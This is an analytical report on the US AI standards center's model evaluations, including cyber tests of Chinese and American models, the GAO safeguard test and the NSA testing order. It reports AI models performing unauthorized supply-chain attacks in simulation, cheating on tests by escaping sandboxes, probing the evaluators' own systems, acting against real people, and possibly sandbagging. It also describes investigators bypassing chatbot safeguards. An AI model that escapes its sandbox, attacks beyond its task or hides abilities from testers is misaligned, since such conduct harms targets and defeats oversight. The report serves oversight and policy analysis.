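The center published one joint evaluation with the British institute in 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3 is made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but the assessment also includes results for the leading American models for comparison. The testers turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions.

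In one test, models had to build a working exploit for each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The strongest American models got through 28.5 steps on average. Two of the models the institutes had tested earlier completed the whole attack, one in six of ten attempts and the other in seven. Ten attempts each are too few to show which of the two is better. The attempts had a limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so an attacker with more money to spend might do better.

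The institutes compare models across many tests by placing them on a single scale, using a method much like the one in NIST AI 800-3. A 400-point increase on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%.

The institutes noted the limits of The Last Ones. The network has no defenders or defensive tools, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers deliberately left a route through. It is fair to conclude that these models can attack small, weakly defended networks on their own once somebody has given them access.

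A later British test removed some of those qualifications. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), UK AISI described a harder network with stronger security controls and no planted route. Both of those OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Only eight months earlier, in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a weaker network with a planted route. The testers had again disabled the safeguards, so the results indicate what a thief who stole a model, or a customer who got past its filters, might be able to do.

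Like many of the biology tasks, Zero Energy can no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

Capability tests measure what a model can do when asked. As models act more on their own, testers also want to know what a model does without being asked, which researchers call its propensities.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the British institute gave it a cyber evaluation to see whether it would attack anything outside the exercise. Other AI systems had already done this in real incidents, including through supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker corrupts software that the target relies on. A language model simulated the whole test environment, so none of the actions reached a real computer. The institute turned off the filters that would normally block such activity. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks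 in simulations* (2026), the model made unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had.

A simulation is the only responsible way to run this test, but a model that detects something artificial about its surroundings may behave differently than it would in a real network. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than any single rate, since all of them faced simulations, though a newer model may also be better at detecting that it is in one.

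In July the institute had found a milder version of the same behavior in its ordinary tests. The models had to find a flag within set limits, and going outside the limits counted as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gave these rates, from 475 runs for each model:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
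| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, each rate has a margin of error of two or three percentage points if the runs were independent. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is therefore real, but differences between adjacent rows may be due to chance. Some models searched the web for answers. Others broke out of the closed environment or attacked systems other than the target.

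When a model cheats by looking up the answer, its capability score is too high, because it hasn't shown that it can do the task. But breaking out of the test environment takes hacking ability, which the score does not record. In the worst case, the institute had set up a task wrongly, so that no one could solve it. One model kept going, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage, and the score alone would have shown only a failed task.

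### The Government Accountability Office's test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, ran a separate test in spring 2026. Its investigators covertly used four popular chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to see whether they would help plan an attack. GAO has no testing agreement with the developers and did not need one for this work. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the study, and GAO released it in November.

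ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that the investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a homemade bomb or an attack on the electrical grid, and ran the experiment once per chatbot. All four produced usable plans in less than 12 hours. Safeguards responded in every case by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them each time with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

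This is a safeguard test, and in one respect a better one than most of the center's could be, because the investigators used the same products as everyone else and the companies didn't know the customer was the government. It also shows that a federal office can learn something important about American models without special access.

GAO ran its experiment once on each chatbot, which proves that someone could defeat the safeguards but doesn't show how often an ordinary person would. The investigators were persistent and knew the techniques. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* also states that the information was not new, and that the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. That last claim, about uplift, may well be true, but GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot to test it.

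The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Nobody can confirm that without rerunning the test, and it is worth rerunning regularly because the result may change.

### What the tests miss

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. It could also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, if it had a reason to hide an ability. Either way, the test result wouldn't apply after release.

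The British institute looked for signs of this in an April 2026 case study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues. Testers gave four models chances to sabotage AI safety research and confirmed no instance of sabotage. They also counted how often the models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to a summary by Nexairi Mentis. The newer model may have been less likely to identify the scenarios as possible tests, or it may have done so just as often without writing it down. Counting remarks cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the second would be more worrying.

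Testers can reduce the problem by making scenarios more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real use. They can also check whether tests predict a model's behavior after release, but only the developer has most of the records of that behavior, so a government will need the developer's help long after release.

More realistic tests can also be more dangerous. The British institute gave its agents internet access in a cyber test because real attackers have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real targets, and the institute reported in August 2026 that they had taken sustained action against real people. The institute stopped its riskiest cyber evaluations for weeks. By October it had resumed most of its testing with tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during the runs and a new approach to test design, as it explained in *Building a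 more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded to incidents of this kind with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for organizations that train or test AI agents. Its ten practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, strengthening containment before restarting an agent, and notifying the government. These precautions are sensible, but they take time, and some make a test less realistic. An agent without internet access is a weaker attacker than the one a criminal would use, so safer tests will tend to understate the danger.

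## What changed when the Safety Institute became a standards center in 2025

The AI Safety Institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. In the same statement, he gave the staff a new list of duties. The center has since continued to test American models, mostly in private, but nearly all the results it has published are for Chinese models.

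### Safety and security

Under Biden, AI safety meant preventing harm from AI more or less regardless of the cause, including criminal misuse, ordinary malfunctions and models that pursue something their developers never intended. AI security under Trump focuses on enemies who might use a model as a weapon, attack it or plant something in it.

In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service gave encoding alignment with human values as an example of safety, and protecting AI from cyberattacks as an example of security. Security at the center covers more than that example. Lutnick's list of security risks includes biological and chemical weapons, where the worry is that the model will help an attacker.

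Both administrations would want the center to test whether a model can guide a novice through making a toxin, and an uplift study would serve either of them. Biden's officials would call this a safety problem because people could die, while Trump's would call it a security problem because someone could use the toxin as a weapon.

Lutnick's list has no obvious place for a model that deceives its developer, for example by claiming to have checked code when it had not, or by hiding an ability during a test. This is a safety problem in the older sense, because there is no attacker. Lutnick did ask the center to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems.

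The topic came back within two months under other names. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, described a call for investment in AI interpretability, control and robustness as central to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, may help researchers catch a model that is lying. In June 2026 Trump directed national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", terms that are hard to apply to a model that deceives its developer.

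A backdoor is a behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. If a Chinese company planted one in its model, that would clearly be a security problem. But testing for backdoors is much like testing for deception, since both require finding behavior that the model doesn't show in ordinary tests. Testers can't tell from the output alone whether a spy planted the behavior or it arose by accident in training. American models could also have backdoors if someone put poisoned text in their training data.

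The two words differ mainly in the cause of harm they imply, and a test often can't detect that cause. A center with good tests for one therefore has much of what it needs for the other. The choice of word has more effect on which problems the staff are told to look for, and the problem most easily left out is an American model that misbehaves without being prompted to.

### The old instructions and the new ones

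Raimondo's May 2024 strategic vision for the institute was based on the principles that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that safety depends on science. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed three goals: advancing that science, spreading safety practices, and supporting the institutions and communities that work on them. Raimondo also wanted "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules for AI.

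Lutnick took a different tone in the U.S. Department of Commerce's statement, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", although the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone. He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, and in the next sentence that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". Paulo Carvao, writing the next day, found this language somewhat contradictory (Carvao, 2025).

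Seven weeks later, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has "Winning the Race" on its cover. Its introduction compares AI to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprinted the introduction with comments from the think tank's researchers.

| | Raimondo, May 2024 | Lutnick, June 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
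|---|---|---|---|
| American models | Test for potential and emerging risks | Test for demonstrable risks to national security | Test for national security risks, together with developers |
| Foreign models | None listed | Test abilities and weaknesses, look for backdoors and foreign influence, track adoption | Publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models |
| Guidance | How to evaluate and reduce risks | How to measure and improve security | How agencies can run their own evaluations; incident response |
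| Other countries | Build a network of safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation; dominate international standards | Set global standards by winning the race |

Most of the testing work survived. The center stayed at NIST, kept its voluntary agreements with developers and continued working with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told the center to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and told NIST and other agencies to prioritize recruitment, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, was particularly pleased with the section on such evaluations, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

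The language of human rights and the goal of spreading safety practices disappeared. The White House also wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

The largest additions all concern foreign countries. Lutnick's list made the center responsible for assessing rival countries' AI, how widely people adopt it, and which country is ahead. The Action Plan added a test of whether Chinese models follow the Communist Party line.

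A smaller change of wording may also matter. In 2024 the institute planned to test for "potential and emerging risks", but Lutnick told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks". Deception by a model that can't yet do much damage is harder to demonstrate than the ability to hack into a computer, and the old wording gave the staff a better reason to study it early.

### Whether only the name changed

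People disagreed about the renaming from its first weeks. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation that called it the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The advocacy group wanted the office to survive, so it had little to gain from criticizing Lutnick's changes. A month later, Carvao (2025) instead saw a pivot from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) fell between the two, predicting more attention to the potential of commercial AI alongside continued evaluation of safety and vulnerabilities.

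None of them had any work by the renamed center to judge, but a year and a half of it now exists.

Much of the testing continued under the new name. In 2024 the institute tested models in biology, cyber operations and software development. The center still tests hacking and software engineering in nearly every report, and has added mathematics and general science. It has also continued the work on agent hijacking that the institute began with Claude in January 2025. Some reports now also cover prices, download numbers and political bias.

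The guidance has changed more. The institute's first draft guidance, published by NIST in 2024, was meant to help developers evaluate and mitigate risks, and a second draft followed under the same name. Most of the center's guidance since then has been about measurement, including how to run benchmarks, analyze scores and study uplift. The center rarely gave advice about what to do after a test found a danger until October 2026, when it helped write practices for containing AI agents that get out of control. Loss of control is a safety problem by almost any definition, but the government published the advice as preparation for security incidents.

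The center also kept its seat in the international network, but the focus moved from safety to measurement. Raimondo had announced it as a network of AI safety institutes, with partners in Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European Union, and the Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST still publishes the network's papers, including a list of key practices and open questions about measurement. The center has continued to test models with the British, even though Lutnick instructed it to guard against foreign regulation.

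MacKenzie's statement was right about much of the technical work, and Carvao was right about what the government wanted it for. The same staff, using many of the same methods, now also serve trade policy, government purchasing and competition with China. The House Science Committee also seems to have seen more than a change of name, since its January 2026 hearing charter described Lutnick as having restructured "the institute and its responsibilities" (House Science Committee, 2026).

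### Help for federal buyers

One fairly mundane new use came from an agreement the center signed on March 18, 2026 with the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA buys goods and services for the whole federal government and runs USAi, a platform where agencies can experiment with AI models and adopt them. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the center agreed to help develop ways of testing how well models perform in federal employees' real work, how secure they are and whether they function as needed.

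According to GSA, the center will supply tools, help choose and interpret benchmarks, and help with hands-on testing. The two agencies will also write guidelines and checklists for other departments. Some of these concern "pre-deployment assessments", which here means tests before an agency starts using a product, possibly months after the developer released it to the public.

If an agency wants a model to summarize applications for disability benefits, it needs a test built from realistic applications. A high score on graduate-level science questions is almost no help in predicting whether the model will leave out a diagnosis. Most agencies employ nobody who knows how to build such a test, but the center does, and a few good checklists, written once, might help dozens of agencies.

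This work would probably also have suited the Safety Institute, since an agency that tests a product before using it is less likely to harm people with it. But both agencies presented the agreement as a way to speed up adoption, and GSA's administrator, Edward Forst, linked it to "the global AI race". The work also takes time from a small staff that has to test for weapons risks.

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

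The center's main new task is evaluating Chinese models. In the first report, published on September 30, 2025, the staff compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and the center had built others with universities and federal agencies.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reported these results:

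- **Hijacking.** Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's malicious instructions. In simulations they sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over passwords.
- **Jailbreaking.** This means phrasing a request so that the model doesn't refuse it. With a common technique, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
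- **Cost.** One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.
- **Politics.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.
- **Adoption.** Downloads of DeepSeek models on sharing platforms had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

The hijacking result is the most useful to a company choosing a model, because any agent that reads email will eventually read a hostile message. The capability gap varies greatly by subject. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0% and the best American model 90.2%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the scores were 40.0% and 73.5%.

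In December CAISI reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics benchmarks, by 93.1% to 91.8%. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so testing in English alone would have missed most of the censorship.

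### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

By 2026 the center was measuring in months how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones. It places both on the same combined scale and looks for the date when American models first reached the Chinese model's level. In April it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed on par with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI (2026) got a different result partly because it used some tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On the combined scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

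GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, was closer. The center finished testing it on July 8. The table shows scores, in percent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building working exploits) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
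| PortBench (rewriting software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

A buyer would hardly notice a difference on the last two rows, and the test is nearly too easy to measure one. The gap is in long practical tasks. PortBench is also the center's own private test, so no developer could have trained on it. Chinese models may do relatively badly there because they have seen questions like those in the public tests, or because they are weaker at long tasks. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

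The center judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, the staff sent it 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. They then gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step but didn't mention malice, and it never refused, so a criminal could get its help by leaving out the motive. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The biology test measured only willingness and detail, so a detailed wrong answer would still count against a model.

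The model resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek had in 2025. None of the 31 publicly available attacks worked. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that the center's software tailored to it, but not as long as the closed American models.

All of this describes the model as Z.ai released it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its refusals, as the center pointed out. GLM-5.2's safeguard scores therefore show only the minimum a determined person could get out of it.

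### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and a shrinking lead

The joint American and British assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed within days. The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But it did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, for any of the 41 browser flaws, while the leading models did so for an average of 20. UK AISI and CAISI warned that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability was less certain than their estimates for other models because it came from a single benchmark.

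Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, two months after GLM-5.2. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the company held back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Vetted security partners tested the model during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable hacking models for longer by requiring organizations to register before using them.

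The center has also published an assessment of GLM-5.3. Z.ai reports in its model description, *GLM-5.3*, that the new model more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks. Both use the same base model, so all the improvement came from further training. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

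If GLM-5.2's 21.4% on the center's version of ExploitBench doubled, the result would be about 43%, slightly above GPT-5.5 and well below Mythos Preview. This conversion is rough, since Z.ai and the center may run the test differently, but it shows how quickly these reports become outdated. If a company read the GLM-5.2 assessment in July and concluded that open Chinese models were poor at building exploits, that conclusion would have been out of date by September.

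### Whether the comparisons are fair

The choice of American models for comparison can make the Chinese ones look better or worse. In 2025 the center's headline compared DeepSeek with "the best U.S. model", which was sometimes GPT-5 and sometimes Opus 4, both closed models that customers can't download. The closest American equivalent was gpt-oss, which is open-weight like DeepSeek's models. In the center's published scores for eight benchmarks, DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six, and gpt-oss led only on the two hacking tests. A reader who wanted an open model could reasonably have concluded that DeepSeek's was better for most purposes.

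Comparing V3.1 with frontier models is a good way to judge which country is ahead, but not to choose a model for a small company that needs to run it on its own servers. The center's tables included gpt-oss, so readers could compare V3.1 with it themselves, but the headline didn't help them do so.

Cost comparisons raise a similar problem, because the result depends on which American model is used. For V4 Pro, the center published its selection rule, which excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. The center's use of a comparison that favored DeepSeek suggests that it was not merely promoting American products.

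The staff also finalized their benchmarks before they had V4 Pro's results, so they could not pick the ones where it did badly. They reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that they had set up the models correctly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, they used a prompt from Z.ai; scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

The size of the lag still depends partly on how the center combined V4 Pro's scores. It gave equal weight to five subjects, including hacking and abstract reasoning, which had only one benchmark each in the published table and were among V4 Pro's worst. The hacking score was estimated from part of the test. With more weight on mathematics and science, the lag would have been shorter. The lag also compares only publicly released models, so it doesn't measure the gap between what the two countries have in their laboratories.

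The safeguard comparison may exaggerate the risk for people who use GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's online service. The staff ran the model on their own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to that service, but tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters on. The center acknowledged that tests of Z.ai's service could give different results. The comparison is fair for an American business that downloads GLM-5.2, since it would get no filters either.

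UK AISI's own tests support the general picture. They found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged in hacking by about four months on narrow tasks. On simulated networks the lag was about seven months, The Decoder reported, though UK AISI had fewer scenarios there and considered the evidence weaker. In 2025 it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. UK AISI works closely with the center and shares some of its methods, so this isn't a fully independent check, but it has less reason to promote American products.

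The way officials presented the first report is harder to defend. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A model's price relative to a rival's is not a security question, and putting it under the same headline as whether agents hand passwords to attackers invites readers to suspect that the security findings are advertising. As far as anyone can tell from the numbers, they aren't, but a foreign government or a skeptical buyer might not read far enough to see that.

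Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, considers the combination a strength. In June 2026, amid reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings, he asked the White House to let it continue. In his letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he praised the center for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses avoid unsafe models. The reports on China probably won the center some supporters in Congress that an institute for AI safety would not have had.

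The 2026 reports have a plainer tone and include several findings favorable to the Chinese models, such as V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The GLM-5.2 assessment also gives Z.ai's revenue and its stock market value of $65 billion. It includes these figures, which have nothing to do with whether the model is dangerous, because Lutnick asked the center to track international competition. He had also asked it to look for backdoors, but none of the headline findings from September 2025 to July 2026 concerns one. The staff may have found none, or may have left them out of the public reports.

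### What this did to the testing of American models

A center with a few dozen people can't test everything, and three notable Chinese models arrived within two months between June and August 2026. Engineers testing Kimi K3 could not spend that time on unreleased American models. The developers' documents that Transformer checked did not include the center's findings, which would fit the worry that work on Chinese models displaced work on American ones, but this is weak evidence.

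Domestic testing clearly continued, however. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations but published reports on only five Chinese models. Even if each of those models counted as a separate evaluation and the center had tested a few other Chinese models privately, many of the evaluations could still have been of American models. That month, days after the report on V4 Pro, the center signed testing agreements with three more American developers. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called this a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off policy.

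Most of the tools, including PortBench, the hacking challenges, the hijacking test and the combined scale, work on any developer's model. Every report on a Chinese model needs American scores for comparison, so the staff have to test American models too. For the GLM-5.2 report, they measured the full hacking ability of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview using versions without the companies' outer filters. They had negotiated that access for domestic testing, and it improved the report.

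Some of the center's work on Chinese models doesn't help it test American ones. Download statistics and a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points are of little use for testing Claude. The reports on Chinese models also don't give staff practice in working with a developer to fix a weakness before release, as they did with OpenAI in 2025. Working with developers this way may be the most valuable thing the center does for public safety, and it depends on trust that takes time to build.

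The Chinese models have probably helped the center more than they have distracted it so far, mainly because it can download them. Its staff can run open-weight models on servers they control, repeat tests as often as the budget allows and publish the results without asking a company that might withdraw from a voluntary agreement. If an American developer with a closed model withdrew, the staff would know less about its next model than they know about GLM-5.2.

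## Civilian testing in public and intelligence testing in secret

The center needs developers' permission to test their models and the White House's permission to publish the results. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which put the NSA in charge of judging how well American models can hack. A week later, news broke that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings. By late July it was publishing again, but only about Chinese models and testing methods.

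### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Much of the order concerns ordinary cyber defense. Trump told agencies to protect their networks and prosecutors to prioritize cases of hacking with AI. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches.

Section 3 contains the testing program, which officials had to design by August 1. In the text that the White House published, it works like this:

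1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA build a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The NSA's director determines the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defense officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that threshold.
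4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the fourth step run up to the model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* incorrectly described them as running up to publication. If a company plans to give a model to 50 banks and software firms on September 1 and to everyone else on October 15, the government could have it from August 2, more than ten weeks before the public.

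An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Thirty days is probably enough to run automated hacking tests many times but is too short for most uplift studies, so the window suits the order's narrow focus on cyber operations.

Trump also ruled out reading Section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, pointed out that developers "can decline the program" but "can't decline the label." He is right about the text, but the NSA can't run its benchmark on a closed model it doesn't have, so a company that stayed out would probably get the label only after release, when early access no longer matters. The label would be a bigger threat if other agencies used it for other purposes, such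 as export controls.

The order gives NIST a small role. It mentions NIST once, as the agency through which the Commerce Secretary is consulted on the design of the benchmark and the framework. NIST's director is not among the officials whom the NSA's director must consult about the threshold, and the order does not mention the center. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that an intelligence agency makes the final determination, "not a civilian regulatory body" like NIST.

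The order also provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organizations would do the technical work of building the benchmark, so the NSA could still ask the center for help. The order covers only cyber capabilities and does not change the center's testing for chemical and biological risks.

### The instruction to stop publishing

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized a Wall Street Journal report that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed the center to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources. The center was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that many agencies contribute to Trump's AI agenda, a statement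 that neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

There was a plausible reason for a short pause. If the center published detailed hacking scores for several American models and outsiders then learned which of them the NSA had designated, they could work out roughly where the classified threshold lay. That reason doesn't apply to chemistry tests or papers on statistics. The Journal's sources also described a dispute over responsibilities, in which some officials believed Trump had assigned a new group to do work the center was already doing.

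In his June 30 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, Senator Ted Budd called the NSA's expertise world-class and did not ask them to take the work away from it. According to the text his office released, he wanted the two agencies to work together and the center to publish its findings "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and the people who build benchmarks. The published findings he praised were all about Chinese models, so the White House could give him much of what he wanted without releasing anything about an American one.

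NIST's publication list shows three model assessments since the halt, all of Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). The other new items are the October guidance on incidents with AI agents and the November draft on uplift.

American models appear in these reports only for comparison. CAISI named them in its assessment of GLM-5.2, but in the text of the Kimi K3 report, UK AISI and CAISI referred only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". The reports contain almost nothing about what the center's staff found wrong with any particular American model.

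The halt doesn't explain all of this, because the center hadn't published an assessment of an American model earlier in 2026 either. Officials may have lifted the instruction by July or decided that it didn't apply to Chinese models. Either way, the public record on American models was thin both before and after June.

### The framework that companies could read but not copy

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not reveal its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Trump's order classified the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, a White House official replied that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

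The next day, company representatives reviewed the framework at the White House. They could not scan or photograph it, so according to Axios they have essentially had to rely on memory. What the public knows comes from people briefed on those meetings, who gave Axios these details:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It clearly defines neither of these.
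- It excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public release as possible.

The security rules address a real danger. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a reason to target those systems. The preference for testing nearly finished models is more of a trade-off. Testing an early version may give results that don't apply to the final product, but a company that learns of a serious flaw two weeks before launch has little time to fix it.

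Leaving out open models creates a gap in testing. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said of two Chinese model families, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He is right, since Chinese companies have no reason to seek Washington's favor. But American developers of open-weight models could submit theirs, and testing is especially useful before a release that nobody can reverse. Mitchell reported that officials told companies in August they were considering an extension to open-weight models.

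The secrecy drew objections from people who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "baffling" and objected to rules that were both secret and voluntary (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules than Thierer does, said that a rulebook known only to tech companies doesn't work.

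It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since they could also show an enemy what attacks the government can detect. It is much harder to justify keeping a procedure secret when the government wants companies to volunteer for it. Semafor reported that people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing might stay out of the program because they knew too little about it. Most of those companies have less advanced models, but one of them could have a covered frontier model within a year.

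The framework also lacked a process for companies to report publicly on real incidents that their models caused before release. Axios wrote in September that a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had exposed this gap. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA partly filled it, since its last two practices are to notify the government and to share information publicly. Like the framework, the guidance is voluntary, but it is public. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

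### New names and an intelligence chief in charge

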